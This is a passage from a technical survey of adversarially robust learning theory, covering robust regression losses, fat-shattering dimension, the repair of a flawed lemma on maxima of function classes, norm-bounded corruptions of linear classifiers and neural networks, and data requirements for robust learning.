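No comparable theorem seems to exist for robust learning when d_G is infinite. Pabbaraju's learner takes a vote among predictors built from one-inclusion graphs, which fail under corruption as they do with two labels. Bagging avoids that problem, but its proof relies on counting the error patterns of hypotheses in H, and Sauer's lemma does not bound their number when d_G is infinite. *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (2024) treats many labels and corrupted inputs separately. The size of its compression schemes grows with the logarithm of the number of labels in the first case and with log k in the second, which covers only two labels.

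The global one-inclusion graph may be a better starting point. Montasser and colleagues used it to define the direction-free dimension, whose condition is almost the same as that of the DS dimension, with datasets in place of labellings. In their 2022 paper they described the structures in the two problems as "tantalizingly related", but proved their results only for two labels.

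## Real-valued predictions

Many predictors output a number instead of a label. A mail service might estimate the share y of recipients who will report a message as spam, and use the estimate to decide where to put the message. The sender can still choose any version in ρ(x), but the loss now depends on how far the estimate is from y. With all values between 0 and 1, the two usual choices are

robust absolute loss = max over z in ρ(x) of |h(z) − y|

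robust squared loss = max over z in ρ(x) of (h(z) − y)²

Suppose y = 0.8, and h predicts 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 on the three versions of a message. The adversary sends the third version, which gives an absolute loss of 0.5 and a squared loss of 0.25.

For a single predictor, the same version of an input is worst under both absolute and squared loss, but for a mixture of predictors the worst version may differ between the two. Suppose a mixture has two equally likely predictors. Both are off by 0.5 on version a, while on version b one is exact and the other is off by 0.9. Version a has the higher average absolute loss (0.5 against 0.45), but version b has the higher average squared loss (0.405 against 0.25).

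Randomising is less useful here than with labels, because the learner can average the predictions. Both losses are convex, so the loss of the average prediction is never more than the average loss. For example, if two functions predict 0.2 and 1.0 when y = 0.6, each is off by 0.4 but their average is exact. Averaging therefore gives the learner a fixed predictor without the doubling of error that a majority vote can cause. If H is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, that predictor also belongs to H.

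Attias and colleagues adapt the game algorithm to regression. The ERM oracle solves a weighted regression problem, and the algorithm multiplies each version's weight by 1 plus η times its loss. The regret proof requires only that losses lie between 0 and 1, so 4 ln k/ε² rounds still suffice.

### The fat-shattering dimension

The fat-shattering dimension extends the VC dimension, which applies only to binary-valued functions, to real-valued ones. It ignores differences below a chosen margin γ, because a learner that tolerates errors of 0.1 doesn't need to distinguish functions that differ by 0.001. Checking only whether a function is above or below some value would be too sensitive to such small differences. A class γ-shatters the points x₁, …, x_m if there are reference values r₁, …, r_m such that, for every subset of the points, some function in the class is at least r_i + γ on the points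 in the subset and at most r_i − γ on the others. The dimension fat(γ) is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters.

Here is a class of four functions on two messages:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| h₂ | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| h₃ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| h₄ | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With reference values 0.65 and 0.55, the class shatters both messages at γ = 0.25. At γ = 0.3 it can't shatter x₂, where the values are only 0.5 apart, but h₁ and h₃ still shatter x₁. So fat(0.25) = 2, fat(0.3) = 1 and fat(0.4) = 0.

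The fat-shattering dimension, fat(γ), can grow without limit as γ shrinks. One example is the class of all functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] whose slope is never steeper than 1. Such a function needs a distance of 2γ to go from r + γ at one point to r − γ at the next, so fat(0.1) = 6 and fat(0.01) = 51. The class is still learnable, because learnability requires only that fat(γ) be finite for every γ > 0. Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations*, credit the dimension to Kearns and Schapire (1994) and recall that it characterises which real-valued classes are PAC learnable. For functions that only take the values 0 and 1, it equals the VC dimension at every γ up to 1/2.

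### Three bounds for k corruptions

With k numbered versions of each input, the robust loss is again a maximum over k positions. Attias and colleagues bound the gap between training risk and true risk in three ways:

- **Contraction.** The contraction inequality bounds the Rademacher complexity of the robust losses by √k times the complexity at a single position, times a power of log n. An integral over scales then bounds the complexity at that position.
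- **Fat-shattering of the maximum.** A lemma bounds the fat-shattering dimension of the robust losses by k·fat(γ), times logarithms. The same integral turns this into a bound on Rademacher complexity.
- **A single scale.** A direct bound on the sample size uses the dimension only at a scale proportional to ε. About k·fat(cε)/ε² examples are enough, up to logarithms, where c is a constant.

The integral is

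Rad ≤ 4β + (C/√n) · ∫ from β to 1 of √(fat(cγ) · log(2/γ)) dγ

for any β between 0 and 1. Most of the range of integration is at coarse scales, where the dimension may be small. The direct bound instead charges the dimension at the finest scale for everything. How much this matters depends on how fast fat(γ) grows. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with k = 100 and ε = 0.1:

| Class | fat(γ) grows like | With the integral | At a single scale |
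|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 10 at every scale | 10 | 10k/ε² = 100,000 | 10k/ε² = 100,000 |
| Slope at most 1 | 1/γ | k/ε² = 10,000 | k/ε³ = 100,000 |
| Linear, bounded weights | 1/γ² | k/ε² = 10,000 | k/ε⁴ = 1,000,000 |

The direct bound is tighter by at most logarithmic and constant factors, but it is easier to use when the dimension is known at only one scale.

Contraction works better for mixtures because averaging doesn't raise Rademacher complexity, but it can raise the fat-shattering dimension. For example, a class in which each function equals 1 on one message and 0 on all the others has fat(0.05) = 1, since no function is high on two messages. A mixture can give probability 0.1 to each of up to ten chosen messages, so the mixtures shatter ten messages at the same margin.

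### Linear functions

Homogeneous hyperplanes are the functions h(x) = w·x, with no constant term. If the weight vector w has length at most 1 and every input lies in the unit ball, fat(γ) is at most of order 1/γ² in any number of dimensions. Attias and colleagues' bound on the excess risk is then of order √(k/n), up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the dimension.

The assumptions must also cover the corrupted inputs, so every z in ρ(x) must lie in the ball. The labels must be bounded too. If inputs have length up to B and weights have length up to W, the complexity of the predictions grows in proportion to B·W. The sample size can then depend on the dimension again, because B can grow with the dimension. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so its length can reach about 55, and multiplying the complexity by 55 multiplies the sample size by about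 3,000.

The factor √k isn't necessary for hyperplanes, because the same w determines the predictions at all k positions. Attias and Kontorovich quote a bound on how many functions are needed to approximate all such hyperplanes to within γ on a finite set of points. The logarithm of that number is at most of order 1/γ² times the logarithm of the number of points. Applying this to all nk corrupted versions at once, and then integrating over scales, gives

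Rad(robust absolute losses) ≤ C · √(log(nk)/n) · log n

When n and k are at least 2, k now appears in the bound only inside a logarithm. The bound also covers mixtures of hyperplanes if the learner replaces each mixture with the average of its hyperplanes, because that average is also a hyperplane within the same length limit.

### The dimension of a maximum

The lemma on fat-shattering of the maximum has had a more difficult history. It starts by writing an absolute value as a maximum, |a| = max(a, −a). The robust absolute loss is therefore the maximum of K = 2k functions, two for each version. Subtracting y or changing the sign doesn't raise the fat-shattering dimension, so each of the K classes has dimension at most d = fat(γ). (The robust squared loss of a single function is the square of its robust absolute loss. Squaring changes distances between numbers in [0, 1] by at most a factor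 of two.)

Suppose the maximum γ-shatters ℓ examples. The proof bounds ℓ by turning real values into labels:

1. Subtract the reference value r_i from every function at example i. The maximum falls by the same amount.
2. Replace each value by 1 if it is at least γ, by 0 if it is at most −γ, and by an undefined entry, written ∗, if it lies in between. Each class becomes a set of partial labellings. Its VC dimension is at most d, where shattering requires every fully defined pattern.
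3. Fill in the undefined entries of each class with 0s and 1s.
4. Combine one filled-in labelling from each class, giving an example the label 1 if any of the K labellings does. This reproduces the label of the maximum wherever that label is defined. Since the maximum shatters the examples, all 2^ℓ patterns must appear, so the product of the numbers of labellings in the K classes is at least 2^ℓ.

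If the filled-in classes still had VC dimension d, Sauer's lemma would give a bound of order K·d·log K. In 2019, Attias and colleagues assumed that step 3 could always be done without raising the VC dimension. Five partial labellings of three points are enough to show that it can't:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f₃ | 0 | 1 | ∗ |
| f₄ | ∗ | 0 | 1 |
| f₅ | 1 | ∗ | 0 |

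The VC dimension is 1 because every pair of points lacks one pattern. No labelling has (1, 0) on x₁ and x₂ or on x₂ and x₃, and none has (0, 1) on x₁ and x₃. But any two of the five partial labellings disagree at some point where both are defined, so they remain different however we fill in the gaps. A class of VC dimension 1 can have at most four labellings of three points, so the filled-in class, which has five, has VC dimension at least 2.

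Attias and Kontorovich credit Yann Guermeur with pointing out the mistake, and they found variants of it in two other papers. The gap can also be infinite. *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) constructs partial classes of VC dimension 1 for which every way of filling in the undefined values produces infinite VC dimension. Partial classes of finite VC dimension are learnable, so a partial class can be PAC learnable even when no filled-in version of it is, as *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (2023) recounts.

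### Repairing the lemma

The proof doesn't actually need a small VC dimension after filling in. It only needs a small number of labellings, and on a finite set of points Alon and colleagues prove that this is possible. One way to do it is to go through the n points in order and guess each label. To fill in a labelling f, start with the whole partial class V and do the following at each point:

1. Split off the members of V that have label 0 at this point and those that have label 1. Guess the label of whichever group shatters more sets.
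2. If f is undefined here, fill in the guess.
3. If f has the opposite label, keep that label and reduce V to the group that shares it. If f agrees with the guess, change nothing.

Each wrong guess at least halves the number of sets that V shatters. If both groups shatter a set, V shatters that set and also the same set with the current point added, so the two groups' totals add up to no more than V's. By Sauer's lemma V starts with at most (n+1)^d shattered sets, so at most d·log₂(n+1) guesses are wrong. The positions of the wrong guesses determine the whole filled-in labelling, which leaves at most

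(n+1)^(d·log₂(n+1))

labellings. Compared with Sauer's bound for a total class, the exponent has gained a factor of log₂(n+1).

Using this repair, Attias and colleagues obtained a bound of order log(k)·log²(n) times the sum of the dimensions of the k classes, for a domain of n points. A generalisation proof uses only the values on the sample, so n is finite there, but the bound is useless for an infinite domain.

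Attias and Kontorovich removed the dependence on n by filling in labels only on the ℓ points that the maximum shatters. With the count above, step 4 becomes

ℓ ≤ K·d·log₂²(ℓ+1)

so ℓ is at most of order K·d·log²(K·d). They state it as 25·D·log²(90·D), where D is the sum of the dimensions of the K classes. It also holds for minima, medians and means, because those move by the same amount when we subtract r_i from every function. For functions with values in [−1, 1], they prove a second bound of order D·log^(1+α)(K/γ), for any small α > 0, with the dimensions measured at a slightly finer scale. This is better when K is large and γ is fixed.

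They leave open whether K·d·log K is the right order for general classes, as the 2019 lemma would have implied. They prove that the maximum of K classes of affine functions (linear functions plus a constant) has dimension of exactly this order when there are at least four input dimensions, so the log K factor is sometimes unavoidable.

### Counting one function's predictions together

The lemma allows a different function from each of the K classes, but the robust loss uses the same h for every version of the input. The lemma therefore gives a looser bound than necessary for robust learning, just as using separate covers for each position did for mixtures of classifiers.

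Instead of filling in K separate classes, we can fill in one class on all K·ℓ signed predictions. Shattering a set of these still takes distinct inputs, since no value h(z) can produce all four patterns for two thresholds at the same z. The VC dimension of the partial class is therefore still at most d. Every pattern of high and low robust losses comes from one filled-in labelling, which gives

ℓ ≤ d·log₂²(K·ℓ+1)

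For d = 10 and k = 100, so that K = 200, this allows at most about 3,800 shattered examples, while the inequality for K separate classes allows about 764,000. The ratio is exactly K, because multiplying the first inequality by K gives the second with K·ℓ in place of ℓ. Robust ERM for regression therefore has the same kind of guarantee as for classification, and k appears only inside a logarithm.

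### Unlimited corruptions

None of these bounds is useful when corruption sets are infinite. Labels 0 and 1 are a special case of real values, so the 2019 result that some classes have no proper robust learner still applies. Attias and Hanneke (2022) nevertheless prove in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* that every class with finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale is learnable for any corruption sets, in both the realizable and agnostic cases. If the class is convex, the learner can be proper.

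The class with private errors, in which no two filters fail on the same version, shows how convexity helps. The weighted averages of its filters form a larger, convex class. Robust ERM can still choose a single bad filter, because the larger class contains every original filter. But it also contains the average of any 1,000 different filters, which has robust absolute loss of at most 1/1,000 on every message. So a convex class can have a good proper learner even where robust ERM fails.

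Like the 2019 learner for labels, the learners of Attias and Hanneke are compression schemes, but two parts of the method need changing.

Boosting relies on reweighting examples, but a real-valued function can spread its error evenly. If it is off by 0.2 on every example, its average loss is 0.2 under any weights, so reweighting has no effect. Attias and Hanneke solve this by giving each example its own cutoff. They first run robust ERM on the whole sample to get a function h*. Each example's cutoff is the robust absolute loss of h* on that example, which might be 0.1 for one message and 0.3 for another. A new function counts as correct on a version of a message if its error exceeds that message's cutoff by at most a small amount. The learner can then boost on right and wrong answers, and a function that is correct on every version does about as well as h*.

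The reduction from infinitely many versions to finitely many also changes. The learner picks a finite set of versions such that every version is close to one of them in its loss under every function on the list. It can't group versions by identical answers, because real-valued functions rarely give exactly the same answer twice. The number of versions it needs depends on the dual fat-shattering dimension fat*(γ), in which points and functions swap roles. This dimension is at most of order (1/γ)·2^(fat(γ/2)+1).

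### Averages and medians

Attias and Hanneke combine the functions in two ways. One, used by their proper learner for convex classes, is to average them. A few very bad predictions can distort an average, so all but about a fraction ε of the functions must meet the cutoff on each corrupted version of an input. The remaining functions can then add at most ε to the loss. Training each function to this standard takes about fat/ε examples.

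A median is less demanding than an average, because it lies between y − c and y + c whenever more than half of the predictions do, however bad the others are. Suppose y = 0.6, the cutoff c is 0.1, and five functions predict 0.5, 0.6, 0.65, 0 and 0. The average is 0.35, which is off by 0.25, but the median is 0.5, within the cutoff. With the median, each function needs only about fat examples, and a random selection of about fat* functions preserves the median on every version to within a small error. The compressed set therefore has about fat·fat* examples. The disadvantage is that the median of functions in H need not belong to H, even when H is convex.

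The table compares the two, leaving out constants, logarithms and the δ term. It uses ε = 0.1 and a dimension of 10 at the relevant scales, which are proportional to ε. The last column uses fat* = 20,480, which comes from the general bound at γ = 0.1.

| Learner | Examples | fat* = 10 | fat* = 20,480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (proper if H is convex) | fat³·fat*/ε⁵ | 1 billion | 2 trillion |
| Median | fat·fat*/ε² | 10,000 | 20 million |
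| Ordinary regression | fat/ε² | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The large exponents for the average come from both the larger training sets and the number of boosting rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of versions kept. This logarithm is of order fat*·(fat/ε)², so the final predictor depends on about fat³·fat*/ε³ examples. The agnostic compression bound then divides by another ε².

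Attias and Hanneke also study a loss for cases where only large errors matter. It is 1 if the prediction is off by at least η on some version, and 0 otherwise. The learner is allowed some slack β. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.05, it fails on a message only if it is off by at least 0.15, but it is compared with the best function in H under the stricter limit of 0.1. Up to logarithms, fat·fat*/ε examples are enough in the realizable case and fat·fat*/ε² in the agnostic case. The dimensions are now taken at a scale proportional to β, so the learner can make failures arbitrarily rare without measuring the class at a finer scale.

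### Bagging with a median

Montasser and Hanneke and Shaeiri removed the dual dimension from the sample size for binary classification, but no published theorem from 2025 or 2026 seems to do the same for robust regression. *An Agnostic Sample Compression Scheme for Squared Loss of Near-Linear Size* (2026) gives a related result, a compression scheme whose size is nearly proportional to the fat-shattering dimension.

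However, the factor fat* is unnecessary up to logarithms. The calculation below, which is in none of these papers, shows this by combining the counting proof for binomial bagging with the repaired lemma.

In the realizable case, some function in H is within the cutoff on every version of every example. For every subset A of the sample, let h_A be a function in H that meets the cutoffs on all versions of the examples in A. The learner predicts the median of all the h_A. Suppose that leaving out one example at a time produces q mistakes, where a mistake means the median misses the cutoff by at least β on some version z_i of the omitted example.

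- If the median is too high at z_i, at least half of the functions trained without example i are too high there, and similarly if it is too low. So at least a quarter of all the h_A are wrong at each z_i, in the same direction as the median.
- Label h_A with 1 at z_i if it exceeds the cutoff by at least β in that direction, with 0 if it doesn't exceed it in that direction, and with ∗ in between. These partial labellings have VC dimension at most d = fat(β/2). We can therefore fill them in with at most (q+1)^(d·log₂(q+1)) different strings.
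- If A contains example i, h_A meets the cutoff at z_i, so its label there is already 0. A filled-in 1 therefore still proves that A omitted the example.

The last point is what makes undefined entries harmless. The rest of the binary count works unchanged and gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(q+1)^(d·log₂(q+1))

so q is at most of order d·log² d (for d ≥ 2), whatever the corruption sets are. For d = 10 the inequality allows about 8,550 mistakes, compared with the 600 allowed by the binary bound. Dividing by n gives an expected failure rate, and taking the median over prefixes turns it into a high-probability guarantee, as majority votes did for labels. The realizable requirement is then (d·log² d + log(1/δ))/ε, up to a constant.

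For absolute or squared loss without a perfect function, the learner can use the cutoffs from h* and boost again, as Montasser does for labels. Under any weights on the training examples, a bagged median trained on about d·log² d of them meets the cutoffs, with slack β, on all versions of at least two-thirds of the examples by weight. After about log n rounds, more than half of these medians meet the cutoffs on every version of any given example, and so does their median. The final predictor depends on about d·log² d·log n examples, along with their cutoffs rounded to multiples of β. With β proportional to ε, the compression bound gives

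fat(cε)/ε²

examples, up to logarithmic factors. In the table above, this would replace the 20 million by 1,000 before constants and logarithms.

The logarithms are still large, and the exact learner must compute h_A for every subset. The median may not belong to H, so it doesn't help a designer who needs a predictor from H. For convex classes, the average still gives the only general guarantee here for proper learning, with a factor of 1/ε⁵.

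## Norm-bounded corruptions: linear classifiers, neural networks and image experiments

In research on images, the usual corruption set is a ball, which contains every input within a fixed distance r of the original:

ρ(x) = { z : ‖z − x‖ ≤ r }

The norm ‖·‖ determines how we measure distance. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm of a vector is its largest entry in absolute value, so an ℓ∞ ball lets the adversary change every pixel by up to r. A common choice for colour images of 32 × 32 pixels is an ℓ∞ ball with r = 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a ball contains infinitely many inputs, but its simple shape lets us calculate the worst corruption for a linear classifier exactly.

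### The worst corruption of a linear classifier

A linear classifier has a weight vector w, with one weight for each of the p input features, and an offset b. It predicts the label of an input x, +1 or −1, from the sign of w·x − b. Its margin on an example (x, y) is y(w·x − b), which is positive when the prediction is right.

Suppose the adversary adds a change v to x. The margin then changes by y(w·v), and the adversary wants this to be as negative as possible. In an ℓ∞ ball, it can choose each entry of v separately. It lowers feature j by r if y·w_j is positive and raises it by r if y·w_j is negative, so each feature reduces the margin by r·|w_j|:

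worst margin = y(w·x − b) − r·(|w₁| + … + |w_p|)

The sum in brackets is the ℓ1 norm of w. In an ℓ2 ball, the adversary lowers the margin most by moving the input parallel to w, and the reduction is r times the Euclidean length of w. For any norm, the largest reduction is r·‖w‖\*, where the dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

For w = (3, −4) and r = 0.1, an adversary can lower the margin by at most 0.7 in the ℓ∞ ball and 0.5 in the ℓ2 ball. The ℓ∞ adversary can therefore cause an input with a margin of 0.6 to be misclassified, but the ℓ2 adversary cannot.

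The formula replaces a maximum over infinitely many corruptions with a single subtraction. If the learner uses a convex substitute for the 0–1 loss, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − margin), the robust version is still convex in w and b, so standard methods can minimise it.

### Linear classifiers keep their VC dimension

Without an adversary, linear classifiers with an offset, also called halfspaces, have VC dimension p + 1. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, prove that their robust losses have the same VC dimension for a ball in any norm. The proof of the upper bound has four steps:

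1. Rescale w and b so that ‖w‖\* = 1, which doesn't change any prediction. The classifier is then right on every version of example i exactly when its margin mᵢ is greater than r.
2. The margins are linear functions of the p + 1 numbers in w and b. The lists (m₁, …, mₙ) that classifiers can produce on n examples therefore lie in a linear space of dimension at most p + 1.
3. If n is greater than p + 1, some non-zero vector u is perpendicular to this space, so Σ uᵢmᵢ = 0 for every classifier. Flip the sign of u if necessary, so that its entries add up to at least 0. At least one entry is then positive.
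4. Suppose a classifier were robustly right on exactly the examples with uᵢ > 0. Then no product uᵢ(mᵢ − r) would be negative and at least one would be positive, so their sum would be positive. But the sum equals −r·Σuᵢ, which is at most 0. No classifier can produce this pattern, so the robust losses can't shatter the n examples.

For the lower bound, it is enough to place p + 1 points so far apart that the balls around them make no difference.

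For linear classifiers on p features, robust ERM has the same guarantee as ordinary ERM and needs about (p + 1)/ε² examples in the agnostic case. For p = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, that is about 307,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. The learner doesn't need a majority vote. If the adversary can also change some features without limit, the classifier has to ignore them, and the VC dimension falls by one for each such feature.

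Ball-shaped corruption sets do not help every class in this way. Cullina and colleagues also give an example in which the inputs are points with whole-number coordinates and each hypothesis labels one point positive and all the others negative, so d = 1. The adversary can change every coordinate by up to 1. The example uses p negative inputs, where input i has −1 in coordinate i and 1 everywhere else. If a hypothesis's positive point has only 0s and 1s as coordinates, the adversary can move input i to that point exactly when its coordinate i is 0. Every pattern of robust errors on these inputs therefore occurs, so the robust losses have VC dimension at least p.

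Each input in this example has k = 3^p versions, so log k is proportional to p. The earlier bound of order d·log k on the VC dimension of the robust losses therefore grows at the right rate here.

### The extra term in Rademacher complexity

The VC bound depends on the number of features, even when most have tiny weights. By contrast, if w has Euclidean length at most W and the inputs have length at most B, the Rademacher complexity of the ordinary margins is at most W·B/√n.

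Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, prove that an ℓ∞ ball adds at most

r·W·√(p/n)

to this complexity. They also prove a lower bound. The robust complexity is never below the ordinary one, and never below a constant times the extra term.

The upper bound follows from the formula for the worst margin. Corruption subtracts the same amount, r·‖w‖₁, from the margin of every example. The correlation of this amount with random signs σᵢ is therefore at most r·‖w‖₁·|Σσᵢ|/n, and the average of |Σσᵢ| is at most √n. A vector of length W has ℓ1 norm at most W√p, which it reaches when all its entries have equal magnitude. Combining these bounds gives the extra term, rW√(p/n).

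If the learner instead limits the ℓ1 norm of w to W, the extra term is only r·W/√n, and p drops out. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extend the analysis to other norms. For an adversary with an ℓₛ ball and weights whose ℓₜ norm is at most W, the extra term is at most

(r·W / (2√n)) · max(p^(1 − 1/s − 1/t), 1)

as Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, restate it. If both norms are Euclidean, the exponent is 0 and the number of features doesn't matter. The factor of 1/2 is an improvement on the derivation above. Subtracting a constant from every margin helps the class fit the random signs only when the signs add up to a negative number, and otherwise the best choice is a small w.

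For images, the factor √p adds little to the bound of Yin and colleagues. The product r·√p is the Euclidean length of the longest corruption in an ℓ∞ ball of radius r, which is about 1.7 when r = 8/255 and p = 3,072. An image with pixel values typically around 0.5 has a length of about 28, so the extra term in the bound is about 6% of the ordinary complexity. This would increase the number of examples needed by about 13%. The extra term dominates only when the longest corruption is longer than the inputs.

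However, corruption also reduces the margins. Bounds on classification error divide the complexity by a margin γ that the classifier must reach on most training examples. If the adversary can remove half of the margin, the learner has to halve γ and needs four times as many examples for the same bound.

Yin and colleagues tested the role of the ℓ1 norm by training linear classifiers on MNIST against an ℓ∞ adversary, with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Each run used 1,000 randomly chosen training images. The penalty reduced the gap between robust training error and robust test error. The gap grew with the number of features, as the theory predicts.

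### Bounds for neural networks

A feedforward neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, replaces negative entries with 0 (the ReLU function), and repeats this in several layers. The worst corruption no longer has a simple formula, because finding it means maximising a function that may have many peaks. Early bounds avoided this by replacing the robust loss with an upper bound that is easier to analyse.

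Yin and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer, using an efficiently computable upper bound on the loss. At about the same time, Khim and Loh moved the maximum inward through the network, one layer at a time. Mustafa and colleagues object that the resulting bound on the loss loosens exponentially with depth and so may be useless for deep networks.

Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, replaced the adversary with a stronger one. For a fixed hypothesis, corruption turns the distribution D into a new distribution of test inputs within r of D in Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. Tu and colleagues then bounded the loss on the worst distribution within that distance. The drawback is that r limits only the average movement, so the stronger adversary can leave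 nine inputs in ten alone and move the tenth by 10r.

Mustafa and colleagues use their finite grid of corruptions to bound the robust loss directly for networks with any number of layers. If each of an image's 3,072 colour values can take only ten levels, the grid contains 10³⁰⁷² versions of the image, but for many classes it adds a factor of only about 84 to the bound. In general, this factor grows in proportion to √p, where p is the input dimension.

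The argument also covers sets of corruptions other than balls, such as rotations of an image, provided that the loss changes gradually with the angle. If the adversary controls only a few numbers, such as an angle and a shift, the factor depends on how many numbers it controls, not on the number of pixels. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels K. The bound of Yin and colleagues for multiclass linear classifiers has an extra term that grows as K^1.5, a factor of about 32,000 for 1,000 labels.

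For linear classifiers under ℓ∞ corruption, the general method is looser than the exact formula. Its bound contains r·√p, as does the bound of Yin and colleagues, but the grid multiplies this term by another √p.

Xiao and colleagues remove the extra factors for deep networks by constructing a cover that stays accurate at every corrupted version of an input and is about as small as those used for ordinary learning. Their bound matches the best ordinary bound of the same kind, by Bartlett and others. Network width and input dimension appear only inside logarithms, though the bound still depends on the sizes of the corrupted inputs. For networks under ℓ∞ corruption, Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity that again contains r·√(p/n), multiplied by a limit on how much the whole network can lengthen a vector.

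### Too large for trained networks

The ordinary bound by Bartlett and others, as Yin and colleagues quote it, is approximately

Rad ≤ 26 · ln(n) · ln(2m) · (B/√n) · (s₁ × … × s_L) · (Σⱼ (bⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3))^(3/2)

Here L is the number of layers and m is the largest number of entries in any layer, including the input. The spectral norm sⱼ is the largest factor by which the matrix in layer j can lengthen a vector, and bⱼ is an upper bound on the sum of the lengths of that matrix's rows. The formula omits a small term.

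Consider a network with ten layers of width 512, trained on 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. Suppose every spectral norm is 1 and the lengths of each matrix's rows add up to 256, which is typical of a random square matrix of this width. With B = 28, the formula gives about 2.5 million. To bound the classification error, we divide this by the margin. The network can't lengthen its input, so its outputs are at most 28 in size, and even a margin of 28 gives a bound of about 89,000. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about this network's error. Getting it below 1 would take more than 10¹⁴ images.

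The corresponding robust bound has the same form, so it is no more useful here. VC bounds are also too large, because the VC dimension d of a large network is usually at least comparable to its number of weights. For a network with 10 million weights and ε = 0.1, the optimal agnostic rate d/ε² gives a sample size of a billion images, before constants.

The bounds are still useful for comparing how requirements grow, though they can't predict a trained network's robust error. They suggest that limiting the ℓ1 norms of the weights should help against ℓ∞ corruption, and they show that a network's width need not make robust learning much harder than ordinary learning.

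### A distribution on which robustness costs more

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) fix a simple family of distributions and calculate how many examples standard and robust learning each need.

In the Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is y·θ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of its p features. The learner doesn't know θ. Because θ has length √p, a typical feature has a mean of about +1 or −1. The noise is much larger, with σ = c·p^(1/4) for a small constant c. Each feature alone gives little information about the label, but together the features determine it almost perfectly.

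**Ordinary learning needs one example.** The learner uses its one example to set w = y₁x₁, which equals θ plus noise. On a new input, the average margin is about w·θ, or roughly p. Noise in the new input gives the margin a standard deviation of σ‖w‖, or roughly σ²√p = c²p. The average and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to p, so the error rate depends only on c and is below 1% for every p if c is small enough.

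**Robust learning needs about √p examples.** Corruption in an ℓ∞ ball lowers the margin by r·‖w‖₁. If the learner averages n examples, the noise in each weight has standard deviation σ/√n. As long as this is well above 1, the ℓ1 norm of w is about 0.8·p·σ/√n. The average margin stays positive only if p is greater than r times this number, which requires

n > 0.64·r²·σ² = 0.64·c²·r²·√p

On clean inputs, errors in the individual weights mostly cancel out. The adversary makes them all add up by changing each feature in the direction that its weight makes most harmful.

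The following figures come from the same formulas with p = 1,000,000, c = 0.5 and r = 0.25, where every entry of θ is +1 or −1:

| Examples averaged | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | almost 100% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 58% |
| 15 | almost 0 | 0.8% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.0002% |

The classifier trained on one example has a tiny error on uncorrupted test inputs, even though its weights are mostly noise. When an adversary corrupts the inputs, the classifier is almost always wrong.

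Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no other learner can do much better than averaging. If n is at most a constant times r²√p/log p, every learner, including those that use non-linear classifiers or majority votes, has an expected robust error close to 1/2, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

In the proof, θ is random, with independent standard normal entries. Let θ̂ be the learner's best estimate of θ from the training examples. Given these examples, new positive inputs are centred on θ̂ and new negative inputs on −θ̂, with the same spread. The adversary subtracts θ̂ from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so the corrupted input gives no information about the label. The adversary can do this whenever no entry of θ̂ exceeds r in absolute value. With few examples, θ̂ stays close to the prior mean of zero,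 so all its entries are small.

This attack uses one fixed change for each class. The change depends on the training data but not on the classifier, so the same corruptions work against every learner. Schmidt and colleagues link this to the observation that images corrupted to fool one neural network often fool others too.

The logarithm leaves a considerable gap between the two bounds. In the example with a million features, averaging needs about 15 examples, but the lower-bound proof does not rule out success with one. With ten billion features and the same c and r, every learner has an expected robust error of almost 50% after 30 examples, but averaging needs roughly 1,000.

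### Rounding can remove the cost

The number of extra examples that robust learning needs depends on the distribution, as a second model shows. In the Bernoulli model, each feature j is +1 or −1 and matches y·θⱼ with probability 1/2 + τ, where θⱼ is also +1 or −1 and τ is small and positive. With τ proportional to p^(−1/4), one example is again enough for ordinary learning.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that linear classifiers need at least about √p examples here too, up to a logarithmic factor, when r is of the same order as τ. But a learner can first replace every feature with its sign. An adversary that changes each ±1 feature by less than 1 can't flip its sign, so this step restores the original input exactly. With this step added, a linear classifier trained on a single example is robust.

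Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so rounding should help there as well. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed layer whose output stays constant under small changes near black and white. The network then reached good robust accuracy with far fewer training images. At r = 0.1, this layer alone brought an otherwise ordinary network close to the best robust accuracy of the time. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, a similar layer made no significant difference.

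### Why this does not contradict the 2026 theorems

In the Gaussian model, robust learning needs about √p times as much data as ordinary learning. This is compatible with the 2026 bounds of Montasser and Hanneke and Shaeiri, because those bounds compare each kind of learning on its own worst distribution, and the two distributions may differ.

In the Gaussian model both kinds of learner see the same distribution, and it is an exceptionally easy one for ordinary learning. For linear classifiers with a million features and a permitted error of 1%, the requirements are:

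| Setting | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model, c = 0.5, r = 0.25 | 1 | about 15 |
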